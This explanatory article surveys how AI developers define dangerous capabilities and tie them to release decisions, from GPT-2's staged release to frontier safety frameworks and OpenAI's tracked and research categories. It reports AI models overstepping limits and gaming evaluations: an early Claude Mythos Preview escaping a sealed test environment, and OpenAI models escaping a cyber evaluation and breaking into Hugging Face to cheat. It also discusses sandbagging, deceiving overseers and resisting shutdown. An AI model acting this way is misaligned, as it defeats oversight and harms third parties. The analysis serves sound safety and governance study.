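# Dangerous Capabilities in AI Systems and Their Role in Release Decisions

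## Background: forms of release and the origin of the category

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that, if misused or misdirected, would materially ease a credible path to severe harm. Harm counts as severe above a stated threshold, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The usual examples are helping a person with little training make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems with little human guidance. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, and more recently some governments, have treated such abilities as a separate risk category. They have also tied this category to decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and in what form.

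### Basic terms

The models in question are general-purpose. A developer trains one on a very large body of data, and it can then write software, translate, or answer chemistry questions without having been built specifically for any of those tasks. This makes its dangerous abilities hard to separate from its useful ones. In biology, for example, the research skills that speed up drug discovery could also lower the barriers to a biological weapon, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

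Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights (also called parameters). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A model can fail a test because the tester prompted it badly, so evaluators also work on elicitation, which means varying the prompts, giving the model tools or training it further to bring out the most it can do. They choose what to test for based on a threat model, a description of who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and which steps a model would make easier. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use of a model or harmful actions by it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and guarding the weights against theft.

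### Forms of release

A model can reach the world in several forms, and they differ most in how much the developer can still take back.

Every model begins in internal use, where only the developer's staff and systems run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this stage into research and internal deployment, with separate safeguards for each. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection and can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. During internal use, a developer can reverse nearly everything by stopping, retraining or deleting the model, but it cannot reverse what the model has already done outside the developer's systems. For example, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*,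 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic later restricted to partners, escaped from a sealed test environment during internal use and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

The next wider form of release is access for vetted partners, which are outside organisations that the developer picks. If the partners use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can close their accounts. If they receive a copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on a contract and on how well the partners secure their computers.

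General access through a hosted service opens the model to anyone with an account, either on a chat site or through an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor traffic, tighten refusals, ban users or withdraw the model. It cannot recall answers it has already delivered, such as working attack code that a user has copied. These controls also depend on keeping the weights secret, because someone who steals them can use the model without an account. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven included commitments on the security of weights.

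With an open-weight release, the developer deliberately gives up that control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. The developer can take down its download page or publish a better version, but copies already downloaded keep working. Anyone with a copy can run it unmonitored and train away its refusals.

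The same capability can be acceptable in a hosted service but not in a downloadable model. Some developers account for this in their rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum's description of Meta's framework, the company assesses a model's potential to enable a catastrophe in the setting Meta proposes, whether closed deployment, limited release or open weights.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

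In February 2019, years before any developer had a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI withheld a language model, GPT-2, because it feared people would misuse it. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening, the model could continue for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in the training data, but could do poorly on technical ones.

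OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce text at scale for misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It hoped only to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to talk. The phrase "too dangerous to release", still associated with GPT-2, does not appear in the announcement; The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* reports that media coverage used it.

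In May OpenAI moved from refusing to release the full model to a staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, and give selected partners early access to the largest ones. Among the factors it weighed were how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others were likely to replicate it, and whether there was evidence of actual misuse. The smallest version, released in February, had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August (the earlier posts give these sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million). OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

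The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better samples beforehand. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrow set of texts) and produced synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and its own reached about 95% on the full model, so detection alone was not enough. OpenAI nonetheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" with the November release, and added that it could not be aware of every threat.

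Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model was a wise precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Within months, Hugging Face, and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, followed the precedent and adopted staged releases for their own models. The EFF, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding was correct but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release because the work was "very easily replicable", though she allowed that it might set a useful precedent.

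OpenAI's own record supports much of Huyen's objection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. But nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, so OpenAI did get the delay it said it wanted.

It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Readers in the Cornell survey gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so a model with nearly as credible output had been public since August, with no visible wave of abuse. This is weak evidence that the alarm was needless, at least about this model, because nobody would have been in a position to count a modest rise in spam or faked comments.

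A more lasting problem was that OpenAI had no settled way to decide whether to release a model. The benchmarks in its February post covered areas such as language modelling and reading comprehension, but not how much GPT-2 would help a propagandist. OpenAI also had not said in advance what findings would lead it to withhold a model. It therefore had little to point to if critics called the decision arbitrary.

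In the years that followed, developers mostly instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and ChatGPT to the public, and Meta published its LLaMA models openly.

### From a worry to a standing category, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from other laboratories, universities and institutes proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers routinely test for dangerous capabilities and use the results in decisions about training and release. The same year, METR introduced a type of published company policy that states in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

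Anthropic was the first company to adopt a frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These policies typically define capability levels at which new safeguards are required, and many also set conditions for halting a release.

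The conditional form addresses the difficulty OpenAI faced in 2019, because a company need not prove that a feared ability exists or is close. It commits itself to a test and to a consequence if a model reaches a set level. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this avoids both spending on safeguards too early and rushing to add them when the ability arrives. The commitment is only as good as the test, and the company usually writes both the test and the rule.

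The practice became general in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more companies have signed since. The commitments also called for thresholds of intolerable risk, to be set "with input from trusted actors". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase to argue that companies should not set the thresholds alone. The commitments were voluntary, but a signatory that did not publish a framework would be breaking a promise that no company had made in 2019.

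*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) counts twelve developers that have published such a framework. METR had listed the same number in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The Frontier Model Forum speaks of "more than a dozen". According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, two of the six that had published nothing, release open weights, the form of release that is hardest to take back.

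These frameworks now have some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

A framework's commitments can change considerably between versions. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its own policy that August. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from several developers and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A reader of the developer's own account of the revision could not have identified 64% of the material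 changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. A language model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded the material independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

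## What makes a capability dangerous

A company that promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities needs a way to distinguish them from the models' other capabilities. Almost every useful skill could also help a criminal. For example, a smuggler could use a model that translates well, but no one proposes withholding the model for that reason.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed routine testing, also suggests that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that the model is misaligned (pursues ends its developer did not intend). With this rule of thumb, developers don't have to estimate how many users intend serious harm or how well the model behaves. They assume the worst about intentions and ask what harm would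 then be possible, which they can at least try to find out before release. Separate tests, called alignment evaluations, examine how the model is inclined to behave.

Shevlane and colleagues evidently use "suffice" loosely, since no language model suffices for a biological attack on its own, without a laboratory or hands. One of their examples of a weapons ability is a model that could assemble a biological weapon with human assistance, and they point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply some of what a model lacks. But if a model only has to suffice together with what its user can provide, then whether it suffices depends on who the user is, which the rule doesn't specify.

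### Actor, path and constraint

Carter Musheno addresses that gap in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. Musheno defines an ability as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and as significantly dangerous if, as a result, more people could cause the harm, or could cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of detection.

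Musheno explains this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is made up of the actor's expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff, and legal authority. Actors rarely start at the bottom, and a state or a trained virologist may already have most of the rungs. A model adds more, for instance by writing code or troubleshooting a failed experiment. The missing rungs matter as much as the ones the model adds, because an actor who is one rung short has still not reached the gate.

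Combining the two accounts gives a definition with four parts:

- an ability that the model really has, at a stated level and with the tools it would have in use;
- an actor, who may be a novice, an expert, a criminal group, a state or, where the model acts on its own, the model itself;
- a credible path, meaning a series of steps by which that actor could bring about severe harm;
- a constraint on the path, meaning a step that the actor cannot now take, or can take only slowly, unreliably or in plain view, and that the ability makes materially easier.

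When people describe a dangerous capability, they usually leave out whom the model would help and what obstacle it would help them overcome. Without those details, a claim such as "This model can help make a bioweapon" is hard to judge true or false. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing language models, likewise treats a threat model as a precondition for defining a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds an estimate of how much damage would follow. The company's analysts use the result to identify which abilities could serve as proxies for a higher risk of severe harm, and they build their tests around those.

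Some definitions are looser. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines harmful capabilities as a model's "capacity to enhance a user's ability to cause harm", which scores on standard sets of test questions can indicate. The paper concentrates on large-scale harms such as chemical and biological weapons, but its definition is broader. It doesn't require the model to help the user overcome any obstacle, so a model that saved an expert ten minutes of reading would strictly count. The definition also covers only help given to a user, so it excludes a model that caused harm with no user behind it.

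### How much harm counts

A dangerous capability must be able to lead to severe harm, but sources differ on how severe. Shevlane and colleagues give as examples tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets its threshold for economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but its alternative threshold, thousands of people killed or gravely injured, is roughly ten times lower than Shevlane and colleagues' figure for deaths.

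OpenAI has already changed its harm threshold once. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same sum of money but referred only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals", without giving a number. The threshold may change again in the revision of the framework that Constantin reported in August 2026.

A larger difference is that Shevlane and colleagues also count disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. OpenAI's definition includes nothing comparable. A model that is extremely good at political manipulation could therefore count as dangerous under the 2023 paper's definition even if nobody died or lost money, while under OpenAI's definition someone would have to show that the manipulation led to casualties or financial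 losses. The broader definition seems closer to what people fear from such a model, but it is much harder to apply because there is no agreed way to measure when public discourse has eroded "significantly".

Shevlane and colleagues add that the harm must be extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment". This excludes harm that is large only because the model has many users. If a chatbot gave slightly bad financial advice to a hundred million people, the combined loss might be enormous, but it would not be an extreme risk in their sense.

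Both floors are deliberately high. OpenAI says it wants to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. A capability can therefore do a lot of damage without being "dangerous" in this technical sense. For example, a ransomware attack that shut several hospitals for a week could fall below both floors.

### The nine capabilities of 2023

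Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and said the list was incomplete. Some lead directly to severe harm, while others mainly make a system's other capabilities more effective or harder for people to detect and stop.

| Capability | What a model with it could do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in software or hardware, write code to exploit them, operate inside a network without detection | Direct |
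| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or help someone build new ones | Direct |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and get them to do things they otherwise would not | Direct, if political harm counts |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use influence among many rivals | Direct, if political harm counts |
| Deception | Construct believable lies, keep track of what to withhold, pass for a human | Enabling |
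| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong | Enabling |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks | Enabling |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself and its surroundings | Enabling |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems | Enabling |

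Shevlane and colleagues sort the capabilities differently. They describe most of the nine as offensive, because they help in exerting influence or threatening security, and say that some, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned model evade human oversight. The two ways of sorting mostly agree at the ends of the list but match less clearly in the middle. For example, a model that copies itself across the internet has arguably already done harm, even if the deaths or financial losses come later.

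The enabling abilities are easy to underrate. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested does no direct harm, but it lets the model behave differently during the test, which would make the results for the other eight abilities less reliable. OpenAI's framework similarly includes "research categories", some of which pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. AI development has an unusually wide reach because a model that speeds up AI research could help produce any of the other abilities. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes research ability as a potential common cause of the three other risk domains in Google DeepMind's framework.

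Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several of these abilities at once. This follows from treating an attack as a path of steps that must all succeed. If an attack takes five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Making one step certain raises that to only about 6%, whereas raising all five steps to 90% brings it to 59%. In real attacks the steps are not independent and attackers can retry, but the arithmetic shows why a model that is fairly good at every step may be more dangerous than one that is excellent at only one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that several moderate abilities can support effective action within a suitable workflow. It adds that a narrow ability can matter a great deal if it operates through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision.

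An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved such a combination. According to Musheno's summary of the company's preliminary account, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They used a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges, moved from system to system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The break-in was cyber-offence, but it also required a long sequence of dependent steps, which Shevlane and colleagues had listed under planning, and an escape from the test environment, which they had listed under self-proliferation. The damage Musheno describes was far below both severity floors, so the episode is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about the models' abilities.

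### Four hard cases

Language models write good phishing messages. In small tests, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that models could use public information to tailor a persuasive message to a particular person. They reported the result in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many actors want this ability, and it weakens a constraint, since tailoring a message to each victim used to take time. But it usually lacks a path to severe harm. Ordinary phishing ends in stolen passwords and money, and a gang that wanted to bring down a power grid would need much more than a convincing email. So phishing is not a dangerous capability by itself, and most of what OpenAI feared from GPT-2 in 2019 would probably fail the definition for the same reason. That may change if one system can carry out the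 whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a system that scans social media profiles, writes the message, takes over the account, extracts information and hides its traces, and that combined ability could well qualify as dangerous.

How dangerous it is for a model to explain uranium enrichment depends on who is asking. An ordinary person who learns how centrifuges separate isotopes still has no centrifuges, uranium or factory. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what else it needs. Musheno cites a September 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower the barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for such states, for example by helping them decide how to arrange centrifuges, simulate designs or procure parts. It might also, in theory, make a secret programme harder to detect. Most of this is argument about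 what models could do, and it doesn't show that any state has got closer to a bomb. But it does suggest that testing whether a model can help a particular state overcome a particular bottleneck is more useful than testing whether it can explain enrichment.

In the genome case, Musheno reports that in early August 2026 researchers used genomic language models, specialised models that train on DNA sequences as chatbots train on text, to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that kill bacteria). They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of these and recovered 16 viable viruses, a success rate of a little over 5%. A novice could not have repeated this, because it took expert researchers, fine-tuned models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Because the viruses infect bacteria, the work itself has no path to mass casualties,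 and it does not show that the method would work for viruses that infect people. Musheno thinks such models may strengthen the existing abilities of a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider, so under the four-part definition the result is an early warning about that one kind of actor.

Narrow models can also have dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) excludes narrow models from its definition of "frontier AI", even those that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, because more targeted rules might suit them better. It mentions a drug-discovery system that, when researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find, identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Separate rules are a sensible way to divide up regulation, but the definition of a dangerous capability should still cover narrow models,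 since the constraint on the path to harm weakens whether the help comes from a chatbot or a specialised tool. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) singled out biology models as a massive risk if they advance.

Vulnerability discovery is the standard example of dual use, meaning that the same ability can be used for both harmful and legitimate ends. Attackers and defenders do nearly identical work to find a flaw in a piece of software, but an attacker then writes an exploit, while a defender writes a patch. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that automated discovery might help defence more than attack, provided that defenders are better at finding and fixing flaws than attackers are at finding and exploiting them.

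In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to an encouraging precedent in fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, yet they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. More recently, Musheno reports, AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

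Still, fuzzers are an imperfect guide to the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, says that with suitable tools and access, its model Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Fuzzers leave most of the exploiting to skilled people, so the need for such people constrained attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They note that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

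Vulnerability discovery at this level therefore meets the definition, even though it also helps defenders. Dual use affects what a developer does next. Fortune (2026) reported, for instance, that Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders time to strengthen their systems, which would have made little sense unless the ability could help both attackers and defenders.

### The objection that any skill would qualify

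The choice of which capabilities count as dangerous can look arbitrary from the outside. If finding bugs counts because it leads to hacking, reading arguably should too. Shevlane and colleagues leave out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while acknowledging that these may be relevant to harm, but they include long-horizon planning, which is also very general.

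The constraint part of the definition gives a better rule than the list does. An ability qualifies if taking it away would make the path harder for the actor in question. Nearly everyone who might misuse a model can already read and use a browser, so removing those skills from the threat model changes little. Human criminals can often plan, too, but a model acting on its own has nobody to plan for it, so planning can be a real constraint for the model and only a minor one for a competent gang. The same general skill may therefore qualify in one threat model and fail in another, as it should. Similarly, one of OpenAI's five criteria for the abilities it tracks most closely requires the harm to be "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI.

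The boundary is still not sharp. Judging whether a model makes a step "materially" easier requires measuring what people achieve with and without it. Anderljung and colleagues said it was not clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Their examples, such as a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise new chemical weapons, are clear cases.

The objection is right that dangerous capabilities are often high levels of ordinary ones. A model that can break into hardened systems can do so mostly because it is very good at programming, and a developer cannot train that skill out without ruining the product. Tests therefore have to detect a level of skill, in combination with other skills, and any restriction will also affect people doing legitimate work.

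### The objection that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that, with a few exceptions, it is not meaningful to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. In their phishing example, the text of the email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the linked page or attached file, which the model is not given. A model could therefore refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general synthetic biology. A model that refused to write falsehoods would not stop disinformation either, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They conclude that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things, and that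 the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

Most of this is convincing as a claim about safety. In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (listed as Cullen, 2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects mainly to the claim's blanket form. Some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and it takes care to work out which. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they say that testing and training models is not useless.

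But a dangerous capability differs from a lack of safety, as Anthropic's June 2026 releases show. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company released one model under two names. Fable 5, the widely available version, came with safeguards that block certain queries, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, and pass them to another model. A new version of Mythos was the same model without some of those safeguards. The two versions were not equally safe to release, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as support. Both still had the same underlying ability, which would remain if someone stole the weights and ran them without safeguards.

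The four-part definition also depends on context, because it includes an actor and an obstacle outside the model. An ability can therefore become more or less dangerous while the model stays the same. Musheno discusses the screening of DNA orders, which can stop a digital design from becoming a physical virus. The US health department issued a screening framework in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Better screening would restore a constraint on turning designs into viruses, which would immediately make every model that helps with genome design less dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues also accept that danger depends on context. They list factors beyond the AI system first among the limits of testing, and they leave out risks that depend especially heavily on wider social and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them.

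Narayanan and Kapoor even recommend something close to dangerous-capability testing. They want testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that defenders get early warning, rather than ask whether people can misuse it, which they say is always possible. Their example of a useful finding is that AI can now automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. They would use that finding to strengthen defences outside the model, and they doubt that withholding the model from the public achieves much for long. In the 2026 essay they say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they expect openly downloadable models to catch up within months.

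## Which capabilities are listed, and which are left out

More abilities fit the four-part definition than a developer could test before every release, so developers work from short lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures these for every release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a set level. The framework also has "Research Categories" for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

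These lists date from April 2025. OpenAI is rewriting the framework because, according to Constantin, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised version as of early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still groups its capability tests under the same three tracked categories.

### OpenAI's five criteria

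OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm above OpenAI's severity floor.
- Net new: without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
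- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

Four of these criteria concern the harm, but "measurable" concerns the state of testing, so an ability can be left off the tracked list only because nobody knows how to test for it. There is still a reasonable case for the criterion, since a company that promises to act at a level nobody can detect has committed to very little. But it means that an ability's absence from the list is poor evidence that the ability is harmless.

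Biological weapons meet all five criteria fairly easily. The path to harm is plausible because a model could help someone with basic technical training at each of the five stages OpenAI identifies: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The risk can be measured, at least by proxy, because specialists have written tests for all five stages, including questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. On severity, OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to make a new agent as lethal and transmissible as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. The harm is net new if novices could not have made such weapons with the tools of 2021. It is also irreversible, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

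OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category. It prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for both. This is a weakness because a model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at biology could look safer than it was.

### Why nuclear weapons moved off the tracked list

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list, even though a nuclear explosion is severe and irremediable. It argued that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon takes much more expertise, which is classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

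OpenAI did not publish a judgment on each criterion, but these reasons bear mainly on two of them. The physical obstacles make the path less plausible, and the secrecy makes the ability hard to measure. Whether the harm would be net new depends on the actor, because states have built nuclear bombs since 1945 but no terrorist group has.

The argument from physical obstacles works well for a novice but is weaker for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. OpenAI's description of the research category allows for this, since it includes significantly speeding up a nuclear programme while it remains undetected. The argument from secrecy seems to be a reason to test with a government, which OpenAI says it intends to discuss with US officials.

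OpenAI gives less of a reason for moving radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one does not require fissile material or a working bomb design. Such a weapon might well fall below OpenAI's severity floor, but OpenAI says only that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and that it will put them first.

After the change, OpenAI still builds safeguards against dangerous weapons queries and tests whether its models refuse them. But the framework has no nuclear threshold that would trigger new safeguards before a release. A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, but its two higher tiers for that group describe only chemical and biological threats.

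### Abilities that weaken tests and safeguards

The other four Research Categories mostly concern what a model might do without human direction:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no human directing it;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently on safety tests than in real use;
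- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in safety code.

OpenAI previously grouped several of these with self-improvement under the tracked heading "Model Autonomy". In 2025 it split that heading, kept self-improvement on the tracked list, and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list because their threat models were not yet mature. The research categories still have some practical effect. If a model sandbags, for instance, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

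The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came very close to OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy, which gives some reason to doubt that the category belonged on the research list. OpenAI's 2025 framework had anticipated something like it, warning that a model with both strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

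It is less clear that tracking autonomy would have prevented the incident. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made that mistake even though it already tracked cybersecurity.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version removed it from the framework entirely. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. Again it did not go through the criteria one by one, but it is possible to work out roughly how persuasion fares:

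- Plausible: one can imagine a path, such as a propaganda campaign that helps start a war, but it runs through the decisions of many people, any of whom might break it.
- Measurable: researchers can measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, but there is no agreed way to get from that number to the likelihood of a catastrophe.
- Severe: political damage alone does not count towards OpenAI's floor.
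- Net new: propaganda is very old, but cheap, individually tailored conversations with millions of people arguably are new, and the criterion takes account of scale and cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people can change their minds back, although a country cannot easily rerun an election.

Persuasion therefore does badly on several criteria, but the main objection to listing it is that its harms are not severe enough. That objection would largely disappear under the broader definition of severe harm that Shevlane and colleagues used.

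According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Many of these measures are sensible responses to propaganda, much of which depends on accounts and distribution rather than the quality of the text. But they mostly govern how people use a model, and none commits OpenAI to delay releasing a model because it is far more persuasive than its predecessor.

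Fortune (2025) reported that the wider set of changes divided AI safety and security experts. Some praised the clearer categories and greater attention to autonomous replication and evasion of safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk, and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

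Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Both companies therefore make severe harm a criterion, and they seem to differ mostly over whether the path to it is credible enough to justify monitoring the ability now.

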